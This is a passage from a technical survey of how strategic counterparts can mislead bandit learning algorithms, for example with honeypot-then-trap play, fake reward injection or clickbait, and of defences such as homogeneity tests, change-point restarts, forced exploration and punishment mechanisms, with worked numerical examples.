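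The test limits how far an attacker can mislead the learner without raising an alarm. If there has been no alarm, each action has some value that lies in all of its intervals. If these values were the true means, the record would look like a normal one from an honest environment. A rule that performs well in every honest environment therefore also performs well when measured against these values, and the attacker can mislead the learner only as far as they can differ from the real means. Wang and colleagues use this argument to extend the protection to a class of learning rules, with the threshold doubled to 2β(1), or about 0.72. The class includes any rule, such as UCB1, that is certain to have low regret whenever the averages stay close to fixed means, whatever random choices the rule makes.

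Outside that class, a learning rule can be open to hidden attack in every environment. Wang and colleagues construct one that performs about as well as UCB1 in honest conditions, up to a constant factor. Even with the test in place, an attacker can make it play any chosen target in all but about log T rounds, using total manipulation of order log T. The attack succeeds with probability as close to 1 as the attacker likes. The rule is highly artificial, because it reacts in special ways to reward patterns that honest environments rarely produce. No designer would choose it, but its existence proves that good performance in honest conditions plus a homogeneity test isn't enough for a general guarantee.

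### Attacks since 2024

Later work gives the attacker more realistic powers. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can rewrite every customer's restaurant rating, and that a system could filter out or flag values outside the normal range. Their attacker can only add fake records to the learner's history, each with a legitimate value, such as one star out of five. They prove that this attacker can mislead UCB1 and several other rules with a number of fake records that is small compared with T.

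The learner in their model treats fake records like real ones. But a fake record with a legitimate value can still be inconsistent with an action's earlier rewards. The homogeneity test raises an alarm if the fake records lower an action's average by more than the sum of the before and after radii. The test might catch some of these attacks, but their analysis covers only a learner that doesn't use such a test.

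In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026), the attacker adds fake records to a log that the learner receives before deployment, and does nothing after that. A monitor that used this log as its baseline would compare later rewards with corrupted data.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, one of whom also co-authored the homogeneity test, give a criterion for when an environment can be poisoned with little manipulation. Such an attack exists exactly when an attacker can give the target behaviour a positive margin over the alternatives without changing the rewards that the target behaviour itself earns. The criterion does not account for detection, so an environment can count as attackable even if the attack would be obvious from the rewards.

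### The test applied to the honeypot

The theorems about undetected attackers don't cover the honeypot. They limit what an attacker can achieve by altering genuine rewards by a given total amount, but a leader who plays legally alters no rewards. They also assume the target's true mean is fixed, while the leader's strategy is to change it. The follower can still run the test, which requires only the reward history.

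Suppose the follower does so with δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, a value that is valid for any rewards between 0 and 1. After 1,000 honeypot rewards of 1, the radius for Left is 0.097, so the lower end of its interval is 0.903. After q further rewards of 0.45, Left's average has fallen by 0.55q/(1000 + q). The follower raises an alarm when

$$\frac{0.55\,q}{1000+q}\;\ge\;\beta(1000)+\beta(1000+q).$$

Both sides are about 0.178 at q = 480, so the alarm comes after about 480 rounds of the trap. This cuts the 3,526-round lock-in to about a seventh of its length. All figures in this subsection are calculated.

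That is still slow for a fall from 1 to 0.45. The follower is testing Left's average since the start of the game, and 1,000 old rewards outweigh the new ones. After 100 trap rewards, the average is still 0.95. The delay depends on the length of the honeypot:

| Plays of Left in the honeypot | Trap rounds before the alarm | Trap rounds before the follower leaves anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | no alarm | about 450 |
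| 100 | about 300 | about 860 |
| 1,000 | about 480 | 3,526 |
| 10,000 | about 1,370 | about 19,300 |

A longer honeypot narrows the intervals, so a smaller fall in the average is enough to trigger an alarm. But it also dilutes each trap reward more, and the dilution has the larger effect. For long honeypots, the delay grows roughly like the square root of the honeypot's length.

Short honeypots cause the opposite problem. After 20 rewards of 1, the radius is still 0.52, so the interval reaches down to 0.48. Left's average never falls far enough below 0.48 to cause an alarm, even after the leader returns to its Stackelberg mixture. In this game, the test therefore misses the 20-play honeypot, which is profitable for the leader, and catches the 1,000-play one, which is not. Honeypots of up to about 70 plays are profitable, and with fewer than about 40 the follower leaves before the alarm.

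If the designer knew that the noise was no larger than σ = 0.1, the alarm would come much sooner, after 11 trap rounds for the 20-play honeypot and after about 75 for the 1,000-play one.

More exploration would also help. With the original UCB1 bonus, the follower would have left Left long before the 480-round alarm.

The delay after a long honeypot comes from how this test averages, and other tests can avoid it. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) uses the same kind of alarm but starts a new series of intervals at every observation, so one series always begins right at the change. With σ = 0.5 and the total probability of a false alarm still at most 5%, this would cut the delay after the 1,000-play honeypot from about 480 rounds to about 70.

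## The case for watching for sudden changes and starting afresh

The homogeneity test is slow after a long honeypot because it uses an action's average reward since the start of the game. A change-point test checks whether that average has shifted by splitting the action's rewards into an earlier and a later part at every possible point and comparing the two averages. If they differ at any split by more than noise could plausibly explain, the learner raises an alarm, discards what it has learned and starts again.

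Researchers developed this method mainly for changes that nobody plans, such as shifts in what a website's users like. A leader who sets a trap also produces a sudden change, so the same test should detect it, but the leader chooses when the change happens and how large it is.

### Comparing the rewards on either side of every split

The usual measure is the generalized likelihood ratio, which compares how well two separate averages explain the rewards with how well a single average does. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, give versions for several kinds of noise. Suppose an action has paid n rewards, and write a for the average of the first s and b for the average of the rest. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the statistic simplifies to

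$$G_n=\max_{1\le s<n}\ \frac{s(n-s)}{n}\cdot\frac{(a-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The learner raises an alarm when this reaches a threshold. One threshold that keeps the probability of a false alarm below δ is

$$\left(1+\frac1n\right)\ln\frac{3n^{3/2}}{\delta}.$$

It grows slowly with n, which allows the learner to run the test after every reward.

When one part is much shorter than the other, s(n − s)/n is close to the length of the shorter part. The test therefore needs enough rewards on both sides of the change, and that number grows like 1/(a − b)². Halving the shift makes the delay about four times as long.

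Checking every split after every round is slow in a long game. Besson and colleagues find that a learner loses negligible reward by checking only some of the splits.

### The honeypot against a follower that restarts

Kocabay and colleagues ran their two-by-two game against a follower with a simple change-point defence, which resets UCB1 when an action's reward drops. The honeypot again lasted 1,000 plays of Left. The leader switched to the trap at round 1,002 and the follower escaped at round 1,005, so the lock-in fell from 3,526 rounds to 3. The leader earned 94,482 over the whole game, 527 less than a leader who played the Stackelberg mixture throughout.

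Most of that loss comes from the honeypot. The leader earns nothing for about 1,002 rounds, in which the comparison leader would have earned about 476 (a calculated figure). The restart also erases the small surplus in Left's average that produced the 55,179-point gain against the undefended follower, so the follower again plays Left in about 52% of rounds.

However, the three-round lock-in comes from an experiment that favours the defence. The rewards have no noise, so a single reward is enough to reveal the change. The drop is also large, and the leader doesn't try to keep it below the detector's threshold. Without noise, the experiment also can't show how often the detector would raise false alarms.

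A likelihood-ratio test on noisy rewards would take longer. The table gives estimates for rewards that average 1 in the honeypot and 0.45 in the trap, with a total false-alarm probability of 5% split equally between the two actions. The first two rows assume normal noise with σ = 0.5. The second row uses the higher threshold from *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025). The last two rows use a version of the test that Besson and colleagues designed for rewards between 0 and 1. All the delays assume that the observed averages equal their expected values, so individual runs would vary.

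| Test | Trap rounds before the alarm, after 20 honeypot plays | After 1,000 honeypot plays |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, threshold given above | no alarm | 26 |
| Normal noise, Huang and Veeravalli's threshold | no alarm | about 115 |
| Rewards between 0 and 1, proven threshold | no alarm | about 21 |
| Rewards between 0 and 1, threshold recommended for practice | about 17 | about 5 |

Even a delay of 115 rounds is much shorter than the 480 that the homogeneity test needs after the long honeypot. The delays in the last row are so short because 1,000 rewards at the very top of the range imply little noise, so any lower reward is strong evidence of a change. But Besson and colleagues recommend that threshold based on simulations, and its false-alarm rate is unproven.

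Huang and Veeravalli also prove an upper limit on the delay that holds with high probability. For this game, the limit is about 1,280 rounds, though their simulations show that it is loose.

None of the three tests with a proven false-alarm rate detects the short honeypot, which is the profitable one in this game. With the threshold in the first row, the test starts to detect honeypots at about 24 plays, compared with about 40 for the homogeneity test. Above about 24 plays, the alarm comes early enough to make the honeypot unprofitable, but the leader can still profit from a shorter one.

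A smaller drop also delays the alarm. After 1,000 honeypot rewards, the same test takes 26 rounds to detect a drop of 0.55, about 93 for a drop of 0.3 and about 240 for a drop of 0.2. It never detects a drop of 0.1, because 1,000 rewards are too few to estimate the old average precisely enough.

### Neglected actions and forced exploration

The follower can detect the trap in this game because it is playing Left when Left's reward falls. A leader could instead keep the current action's reward the same and change the reward of an action the follower has stopped playing. UCB1 plays a bad action so rarely that it may not detect when that action becomes the best.

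Besson and colleagues cite a lower bound by Garivier and Moulines on regret when rewards change. If a learning rule has regret R over T rounds on some unchanging problem, then there is another problem, with at most two changes, on which its regret is at least a constant times T/R. A rule with UCB1's logarithmic regret can therefore lose an amount of order T/ln T on such a problem. A better test for changes can't fix this, because the learner hasn't collected the rewards that would show the change.

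The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the learner plays every action from time to time whatever its record. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, combine it with a change detector and an ordinary learning rule. With A actions, the learner plays each action once at the start of a cycle and follows the ordinary rule for the rest of it. The share of forced plays after k − 1 restarts is

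$$\alpha_k=\alpha_0\sqrt{\frac{kA\ln T}{T}},$$

where the designer chooses the constant α₀. In a two-action game of 200,000 rounds with α₀ = 1, a cycle lasts 182 rounds before the first restart, and two of those are forced. This comes to about 2,200 forced plays over the game if there is no restart, half of them on whichever action is worse at the time.

When the detector raises an alarm for any action, the learner discards the history of every action. Besson and colleagues also study local restarts, which discard only the history of the action that changed. A full restart seems better against a leader, because a change in the leader's mixture usually changes the rewards of several actions at once.

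Forced exploration alone does not protect the follower. If the follower in the honeypot game made these forced plays without running a test, the lock-in would grow from 3,526 rounds to about 4,800 (again a calculation). Each forced play of Right during the honeypot gives a reward of 0 and reduces Right's exploration bonus, so Right takes longer to overtake Left once it improves.

### What the guarantees require

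Huang and colleagues prove that their method keeps regret to the order of

$$\sqrt{A\,N\,T\ln T},$$

where N is the number of changes. Regret here means the gap between the learner's reward and that of a player who always chooses the action that is best at that moment. This is a harder standard than the best single action. No method can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(ANT), so the result is close to the best possible. The learner doesn't need to know in advance how many changes there will be, when they will come or how large they will be.

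However, the proof requires each change to move the average reward of at least one action by some minimum amount, with at least a constant times √(T ln T) rounds between changes. The spacing gives the detector time to find one change and collect enough new rewards before the next. A change that goes undetected for the rest of the game can cause regret proportional to T.

For 200,000 rounds, √(T ln T) is about 1,560, but the constant in front of it is large. For the fall of 0.55 in the honeypot game, with σ = 0.5 and α₀ = 1, the proof requires roughly 700 forced plays of an action before the first change, according to Huang and Veeravalli's formula. Those plays take about 127,000 rounds. (This calculation sets the false-alarm probability to 1/T, about the largest value the proof allows.) A larger α₀ would shorten the wait but lead to more forced plays. As it stands, the theorem doesn't cover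 a 1,000-play honeypot in a game of this length, even though the test would probably detect it.

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to many other bandit problems, including ones with infinitely many related actions. Its theorem has the same two kinds of condition and covers only sudden changes, so it would not apply to a leader who moved slowly from honeypot to trap. In experiments with slow drift, the method still did better than a competing method that gives old rewards less weight, but with faster drift the competitor did better in two of the three settings.

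In the simulations with sudden changes, which didn't enforce the spacing condition, the method generally had lower regret than its competitors but missed many changes. In one set of 50,000-round runs, the detector used only the rewards from forced plays. It found an average of 5.1 out of 9.3 changes, with a mean delay of 1,624 rounds. When Gerogiannis and colleagues let the learner choose its forced plays according to where the evidence of change was strongest, it found 6.3 changes with a mean delay of 1,030 rounds, but its regret stayed about the same (3,083, compared with 3,055 before). In runs of a million rounds, the same adjustment cut the delay from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and regret by about 13%.

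So a learner can have low regret compared with other methods and still miss almost half the changes. That may be acceptable when changes are random, but a leader can aim for the kind of change the detector tends to miss.

MASTER, an earlier general method, gives another reason not to rely on theorems alone. Huang and colleagues report that its detection test can't trigger in games shorter than 143 billion rounds, which includes any game of realistic length. Gerogiannis and colleagues also report an error in its published proof.

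### Switching for good to a rule for adversarial rewards

A restart assumes that the rewards will be stable again after the change. *The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) instead presents SAO, an algorithm that starts by assuming that each action's rewards are random draws from a fixed distribution. If the record contradicts this, the learner permanently drops this assumption and switches to Exp3.P, a randomized rule that needs no statistical assumption about the rewards.

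In a simplified version with two actions, the learner first picks between them at random until one looks clearly better. It then plays that action most of the time and tries the other with a small, decreasing probability. After each round it runs two checks. The first tests whether the better action still leads by roughly the same margin as at the end of the random phase, since a lead that has grown too much is as suspicious as one that has shrunk.

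The second check compares two estimates of each action's average reward. One is the plain average of the rewards the learner received. The other divides each reward by the learner's probability of choosing the action in that round, to estimate the average over all rounds, including those when the learner played something else. If the rewards are random draws from a fixed distribution, the two estimates should be close. They can differ if an action's rewards are higher or lower at times when the learner plays it often.

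SAO has regret of order √T against arbitrary rewards and of order (ln T)² on random ones, ignoring factors that depend on the actions and further logarithmic factors. UCB1 has regret proportional to T in the worst case against arbitrary rewards, while a standard version of EXP3 has regret of order √T even on random ones. Bubeck and Slivkins describe a tradeoff between attack and defence, in which the learner has to exploit random rewards quickly without leaving itself open to an adversary who only imitates them.

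They call SAO a theoretical proof of concept, and the length of its random phase shows why. That phase ends when the estimated averages differ by 24C/√t after t rounds, where C is of order ln T for a game of T rounds. If C is exactly ln T and the game lasts 200,000 rounds, this takes about 86,000 rounds even when one action always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. A 1,000-round honeypot couldn't lure such a learner, but only because the learner would still be choosing at random.

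Later researchers made the idea more practical and studied its limits. In *Best of both worlds*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2018) credit Seldin and Slivkins with a practical algorithm in 2014 and Auer and Chiang with a lower bound and a refined upper bound in 2016. *Best of both worlds* itself considers a learner that has a fixed number of plays to identify the best action and isn't judged on the rewards it collects along the way. It proves that, in general, no such learner can achieve the best possible error rates for both random and adversarial rewards. Robustness to an adversary makes some random problems harder to solve. This doesn't contradict the results for SAO, which has a different goal, low regret.

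SAO's permanent switch is poorly suited to a honeypot. After the switch, SAO would keep using the more cautious rule and would no longer run its checks, even if the leader set one trap and then returned to a fixed mixture. This is almost exactly the case that Bubeck and Slivkins leave for future work, in which rewards are adversarial for a few short periods and random the rest of the time.

A learner using a rule designed for adversarial rewards can also be influenced. Kocabay and colleagues ran their honeypot against a follower using EXP3, a close relative of Exp3.P. The lock-in lasted only 14 rounds on average, but the leader still earned 82,765 more than the comparison leader, a larger gain than against undefended UCB1. The results varied widely across the five runs, so the exact figure is unreliable.

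The follower played Left in 95% of all rounds. Most of these came after the leader had returned to the Stackelberg mixture, when both actions gave the follower the same reward, so the gain can't have come from the 14 honeypot rounds alone. The follower plausibly kept playing Left because EXP3 favours actions by their estimated total reward, and Left's surplus from the honeypot stays in that total. UCB1 uses an average, which gradually dilutes the surplus. If so, restarting EXP3 after an alarm would avoid this particular effect.

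### A leader who chooses the moment

Huang and colleagues assume that the time of each change is fixed in advance and unknown to the learner. But the leader in Kocabay and colleagues' model watches the follower's counts and averages and switches when Left's index is high enough. It could also wait until random noise had made Left's average unusually low, so that the test would measure a smaller fall.

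If the leader makes a single large change, its freedom to choose the time by watching the rewards probably matters less than it seems. Suppose the test misses a change at any given time with probability at most p. There are at most T times to choose from, so this freedom can raise the probability of a miss to at most pT. The designer can compensate by making p smaller, and the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. This argument still requires the change to be large enough and to come after enough earlier rewards, and the leader controls both its size and its timing.

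The timing of forced plays is a more serious weakness. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that an adversary can easily fool a learner that follows a deterministic schedule by giving it uninformative rewards whenever it makes a scheduled play. In the version covered by Gerogiannis and colleagues' theorem, the detector receives only the rewards from forced plays, which come in a fixed order at predictable times. In the honeypot game, a leader who knew the schedule could play Top in the two forced rounds of each cycle and Bottom in the other 180. The detector would receive a steady 1 for Left and 0 for Right and never raise an alarm. The follower would have to rely on its ordinary learning rule to escape.

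The designer can prevent this by giving the detector every reward, as Gerogiannis and colleagues do in their experiments with finitely many actions, or by choosing the forced rounds at random. The earlier method CUSUM-UCB uses random forced exploration, but Besson and colleagues found mistakes in its analysis. Its proof applies a standard inequality for a fixed number of observations, but the number a bandit learner collects depends on what it has seen.

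A restart also leaves the follower with no history, so a honeypot of about 20 plays can again shift its preference without setting off the tests with proven thresholds. A leader who knows when the follower restarts can begin the next honeypot immediately. Kocabay and colleagues' defended follower faced only one honeypot, so their experiment doesn't measure how well restarts work against a leader who keeps trying.

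## The case for holding the counterpart to a promise and punishing a mismatch

The tests in the last two sections compare an action's rewards with earlier rewards for the same action, so they can detect a change in the counterpart's play only after it happens. If the counterpart has said in advance what it will do, or what its product is worth, the learner can compare the rewards with that statement, starting in the first round. The learner can also announce a penalty for a mismatch, large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

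### Why detection needs a penalty

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, study a platform that recommends one of K items in each round. Every item has a fixed quality μ, which is the average reward the platform gets once a user has clicked on it. The item's seller decides how enticing the headline or photograph is, and so sets the click rate s. The seller wants as many clicks as possible, but the platform wants a click rate that fits the item's quality. In one version of the model, the platform's payoff from recommending an item is

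$$s\mu-\lambda(s-\mu)^2,$$

where λ determines how much a mismatch costs. The payoff is highest at the click rate s*(μ) = (1 + 1/(2λ))μ, which is 1.1μ when λ is 5.

Suppose the platform knows every item's quality and click rate from the start, so it has nothing left to detect, and always recommends the item with the highest payoff. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it can still lose an amount proportional to the number of rounds. If the best item has a quality of 0.8 and the next best 0.7, the best item's seller has no reason to hold back, because it can raise its click rate to 1 and still get every recommendation. The platform then earns 0.6 per round instead of 0.672. (These figures are calculated from the formula. The paper puts the loss at 0.1 or more.)

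### Dropping items whose clicks don't fit their quality

The paper's solution is an algorithm called UCB-S, which doesn't know the qualities or click rates in advance. It recommends the item with the highest optimistic estimate of quality, and permanently drops any item whose click rate is clearly wrong for its quality. Write ŝ for the observed click rate after n recommendations and μ̂ for the average reward after m clicks. The platform drops the item if

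$$\hat s-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}>\max_{\mu}s^*(\mu)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat s+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}<\min_{\mu}s^*(\mu),$$

where μ ranges over all values within √(2 ln T / m) of μ̂. The first inequality catches clickbait, and the second catches descriptions that are too dull. If the platform has dropped every item, it recommends all of them at random for the rest of the game.

In a game of 50,000 rounds with λ = 5 and an item of quality 0.6, the platform's target click rate is 0.66, but the seller chooses 0.9. If the observed averages equal their expected values, the first inequality holds after about 1,750 recommendations. The seller has collected about 1,580 clicks by then and can expect no more. If the item is the best on the platform, an honest seller could have collected up to 33,000.

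A smaller exaggeration would go undetected. At a click rate of 0.70, the platform would need about 72,000 recommendations to be sure of the mismatch, more than the game allows. Even if the platform recommends an item in every round, the item can have a click rate of about 0.71 without being detected (all figures in this example are calculated).

A seller who chooses exactly s*(μ) keeps its place with probability at least 1 − 1/T². In a Nash equilibrium, no seller can get more clicks by changing only its own click rate. In every such equilibrium, the click rates of the best items are within order √(K ln T / T) of what the platform wants, and the platform's total loss is at most on the order of √(KT ln T). Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that no mechanism can guarantee a loss of lower order than √(KT).

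The threat is weaker against sellers of inferior items, because their items would get few recommendations anyway and so they have less to lose. In the paper's simulations, the sellers of four items with qualities between 0.675 and 0.75 adjusted their click rates over 20 games of 50,000 rounds. The best item's click rate settled close to the desired rate, and the worse the item, the larger the gap. Against an ordinary UCB rule, all four click rates stayed close to 1.

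### Comparing claimed value with actual reward

An item's value can also vary from user to user. In *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024), each provider describes its item in every round with a list x of d numbers, such as a score for how well it matches the current user. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the true numbers, with weights θ. Providers can misreport the numbers to get chosen more often, but they can't change the reward.

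If the platform knows θ, each report amounts to a claim c about the reward the platform will get. The platform chooses the item with the highest claim, and permanently drops an item once

$$\sum_{\ell} c_\ell \;>\; \sum_{\ell} r_\ell+2\sqrt{n\ln T},$$

where both sums cover the n rounds in which it chose that item. The last term allows for noise. Game theorists call this kind of threat a grim trigger: a player cooperates until the other side cheats, and then never cooperates again.

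In a game of T rounds, the platform wrongly drops a truthful item with probability at most 1/T². Exaggeration can take only about √T selections away from a truthful competitor, so truthful reporting is close to the best strategy. The allowance for noise still lets an item exaggerate somewhat. In a 10,000-round game, an item chosen every round can overstate its total reward by about 607, or 0.06 per round (a calculation).

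If the platform doesn't know θ, it estimates a separate set of weights for each item from that item's own reports and rewards. It replaces each claim in the inequality with a pessimistic prediction based only on data from before that round. Using the latest estimate for every round would ruin the test, because that estimate is chosen to make predictions match the rewards. This version, called OptGTM, doesn't prevent false reports, but an item that always doubles its numbers gains little because the platform learns to give them half the weight.

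In simulations with five items, five features and 10,000 rounds, OptGTM performed about equally well before and after the providers had adapted to it over 20 games. A standard algorithm without a penalty did better than OptGTM while the providers were honest, but after the 20 games it was almost as bad as choosing at random.

The test has a serious gap because it only checks whether a provider's total claims exceed its total reward. A provider can therefore offset claiming too much in some rounds by claiming too little in others. Suppose an item is worth 1 to half the users and 0 to the rest, while a rival is worth 0.4 to everyone. If the first item's provider claims 0.5 every time, the platform always chooses that item, and the total claims match the total reward. But the platform earns 0.5 per round instead of the 0.7 it would get by choosing the right item for each user. Kleine Buening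 and colleagues describe a similar trick and suggest that it's unavoidable without strong assumptions about the noise. They exclude it from their theorems by assuming that no provider understates its value.

A honeypot builds up the same kind of credit. Suppose the leader in the two-by-two game promises to play Top 11% of the time, so that Left should give the follower 0.5105 on average. The leader then plays Top for 1,000 rounds. The follower receives about 490 more than promised, and each trap round reduces this surplus by only 0.0605. By calculation, the total would fall below the promised amount after about 8,100 trap rounds. A UCB1 follower switches away from Left after 3,526 rounds, so the one-sided test never raises an alarm.

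### Checking each stage separately

Starting a new total at regular intervals would stop old generosity from covering later shortfalls. Li and Zhong (2026), in *MESHA*, run a grim trigger test in separate stages, or epochs, though for a different task. A hiring platform has a budget of T interviews and wants to find the best of K candidates, who may lie about their backgrounds. It interviews all remaining candidates equally often in each epoch, and at the end keeps about half of them. It also drops any candidate for whom

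$$\sum_{t}\Big(\langle\hat\theta,x_t\rangle-\beta\,\|x_t\|_{V^{-1}}\Big)\;>\;\sum_t r_t+\sqrt{2n\ln(2/\delta)}.$$

The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the total predicted from the candidate's reports, and the right side is an optimistic estimate of the total observed in the n interviews. Here θ̂ is the set of weights estimated for that candidate, the β term allows for error in those weights, and δ is a small error probability.

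Li and Zhong prove that in any equilibrium, every remaining candidate passes this test unless the noise is unusually large. They also bound the probability of choosing a candidate who is worse than the best by ζ or more. Ignoring logarithms, the bound shrinks exponentially in Tζ²/(Kd²). But the theorem holds only if

$$\zeta\ge\frac{12\,d\sqrt{K\log_2K}\,\ln(1+T)}{\sqrt T}.$$

In the paper's main experiment, with eight candidates, three features and up to 800 interviews, the right side of the theorem's inequality is at least 42. Two candidates can differ by at most 2, so the theorem gives no information. With the same numbers of candidates and features, the theorem would need about 1.6 million interviews to cover even the largest possible difference. The 42 and the 1.6 million are calculated figures.

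The test also looks weak. MESHA estimates θ̂ from the same epoch it then tests, which Kleine Buening and colleagues warn against. By the algebra of least squares, if a candidate's true average score is positive and their reports are fixed in advance, only noise can trigger the test, however inflated the reports are. The probability of this is at most δ/2. Inflation doesn't help the candidate much either, because the fitted weights bring the predictions back in line with the interview scores.

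MESHA's protection therefore seems to come mostly from interviewing everyone equally and estimating each candidate's weights separately, with the threat of exclusion adding little. It worked reasonably well in simulations, failing to find the best candidate 18.8% of the time with 60 interviews and 5.6% with 800. OptGTM's failure rate fell similarly, and it sometimes did about as well as MESHA.

Equal interviewing matters because a test of rewards can't help a candidate whom the platform never interviews. Li and Zhong show that some algorithms use the pattern of reported features to choose whom to interview, and that inferior candidates can coordinate their reports so that the best one gets no interviews. The inferior candidates still pass the test because their own rewards are consistent with their claims. In the worked example, however, the best candidate also has to submit a false report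 that helps the others exclude it, which a self-interested candidate would avoid.

Li and Zhong also question OptGTM's proof. They say it assumes that each false report still implies the correct average reward, in which case every item would pass the test anyway. Their own analysis of how far the test limits exaggeration relaxes this assumption by allowing a bounded error.

### Testing moves against an agreed mixture

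In all three mechanisms, several sellers or candidates compete for the learner's choice, and they can't affect the reward it then receives. A single leader who controls the rewards of every action is a different problem. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to it. The players agree on a mixed strategy each and then play an infinitely repeated game. Everyone sees the moves but not the probabilities behind them, so a single move rarely proves that someone cheated. If a test finds enough evidence against any player, all of them switch permanently to a punishment. Capitaine and colleagues compare this to anti-doping programmes, which track an athlete's blood values over time and impose sanctions when natural variation can no longer plausibly explain them.

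The first version of the test runs after every round. For a player who can choose among K moves and has promised to play move a with probability w(a), the others compute

$$E_t=\prod_{s=0}^{t}\frac{\hat w_s(A_s)}{w(A_s)},\qquad \hat w_s(a)=\frac{(\text{earlier plays of }a)+1}{s+K}.$$

Here A_s is the move actually played in round s, and ŵ_s is an estimate of the player's mixture from earlier rounds. If the player keeps the promise, each factor has an average of exactly 1, because the promised probabilities cancel out:

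$$\sum_a w(a)\,\frac{\hat w_s(a)}{w(a)}=1.$$

Ville's inequality then limits the chance that E ever reaches c to 1/c. To keep the overall false alarm probability at or below γ across the whole infinite game, the N players start the punishment when E reaches N/γ. With two players and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 40.

Suppose the leader in the two-by-two game has promised to play Top 11% of the time. If it starts with a honeypot and plays Top three times in a row, the first three factors are about 4.5, 6.1 and 6.8. Their product is about 188, so the alarm comes in the third round. An honest leader would start with three Tops only about 0.13% of the time. The promise therefore lets the follower detect the honeypot before the trap begins, even the 20-play honeypot that all the change-point tests with proven thresholds missed. If the leader skips the honeypot and plays Bottom from the start, the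 alarm comes after 68 rounds.

These calculations require the follower to see the leader's moves. If the follower sees only noisy rewards, it can compare its average reward for Left with the promised 0.5105, using the margin from the homogeneity test. With σ = 0.5, this test would need about 24 honeypot plays to raise the alarm, slightly more than the 20 the honeypot lasts. Capitaine and colleagues leave payoff-based tests to future work.

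### A choice between two weaknesses

This test is guaranteed to catch only stationary deviations, where the player uses the same wrong mixture from the first round. If the leader instead keeps its promise for 10,000 rounds and then plays only Bottom, the alarm would, by calculation, take about 1,230 rounds after the switch instead of 68, because the honest rounds count in the leader's favour.

Capitaine and colleagues' second version avoids this by dividing the game into batches of L rounds and judging each batch separately. The punishment begins if a player's observed frequencies differ from the promised ones by a total of at least a threshold δ:

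$$\sum_a\left|\hat w(a)-w(a)\right|\ge\delta.$$

This approach works against any deviation, including one that depends on the history of the game. Either the test detects it at the end of the batch, or the player's gain in that batch is small. (That bound assumes that the other players keep to fixed mixtures. Against a learner, the order of moves within a batch can matter too, and a frequency test ignores it.)

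The drawback is that false alarms accumulate. An honest player with a 0.1% chance of failing in each batch has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 100 batches and a 63% chance in 1,000. Capitaine and colleagues prove that when the players really randomise and δ isn't too large, honest play eventually leads to punishment with probability one. The players may accept this if the punishment comes so late that it barely affects their discounted payoffs, but a wrongly punished player might reasonably object.

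The batches in the theorem are also long. If two players have two moves each and want payoffs within 10% of the agreed ones, the formula gives about 1.1 million rounds per batch. Most games in the earlier sections would end before the first test.

Both versions need players who care enough about the future. Let D be the discount factor, the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. Write ū for a player's highest possible payoff, v for its agreed payoff, u for its payoff under punishment, and τ for the time it takes to detect a deviation. For the test that runs every round, the condition is

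$$D^{\tau}\ge\frac{\bar u-(1-\gamma)v}{\bar u-u}.$$

In the two-by-two game, the leader gets at most 1 per round, 0.89 if it keeps its promise, and 0 if the follower permanently switches to Right. If it takes 68 rounds to detect a leader who plays only Bottom, D must be at least 0.973 for the threat to deter the leader. Slower detection requires a more patient leader, and for a late switch that takes 1,230 rounds to detect, the same formula gives about 0.9985.

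### When nobody has made a promise

Many counterparts never say what they will do. The learner can instead test a hypothesis about their behaviour, as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) propose in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* The hypothesis can be any rule that gives the probabilities of the counterpart's next move from the history so far. For example, the rule might be that the leader copies the follower's last move 80% of the time.

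To test such a hypothesis, the learner uses it to simulate what the player might have done in each past round. Counting how often the player has made each move won't work, because the predicted probabilities change from round to round. The learner scores the real and simulated sequences by how well they fit the predictions, then compares the difference between their scores with the differences among many simulated sequences. This gives a p-value, which measures how unusual the real moves would be if the hypothesis were correct. If the p-value falls below a chosen level, such as 5%, the learner rejects the hypothesis.

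No known score can distinguish the correct hypothesis from every wrong one, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy combine several imperfect scores. They fit a flexible curve to the simulations as the game proceeds instead of assuming a normal distribution, because the combined score's distribution can be heavily skewed early on.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy report high accuracy with little computation in a broad set of experiments. However, their correctness guarantee is asymptotic, so it applies as the interaction gets very long. The significance level also applies to a single check, so a learner that repeats the test after every round will raise more false alarms than the level suggests. The test behind Test-then-Punish avoids this problem. The method is also passive, which they acknowledge can be a drawback. It doesn't try moves that might reveal how the other player would react, so a wrong hypothesis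 can survive if it fails only in situations that haven't come up.

A rejected hypothesis is also weaker evidence than a broken promise. It shows that the learner predicted the counterpart wrongly, perhaps because the learner's model was poor. That seems too little to justify permanent punishment. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest milder responses, such as building a new hypothesis or switching to a maximin strategy, which gives the learner the best payoff it can guarantee whatever the counterpart does.

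### Whether the follower can afford to punish

A platform with many sellers can drop one and still have others to recommend, but a lone follower facing a single leader may have no comparable threat, depending on the game. In the two-by-two game, the follower can punish the leader with little loss to itself. If the follower always plays Right, the leader gets nothing whatever it does. The follower still gets at least 0.5 per round, compared with 0.5105 under the promise, as long as the leader plays Top at most one time in eleven. Neither player can gain by changing only its own play from these strategies, so the threat is credible.

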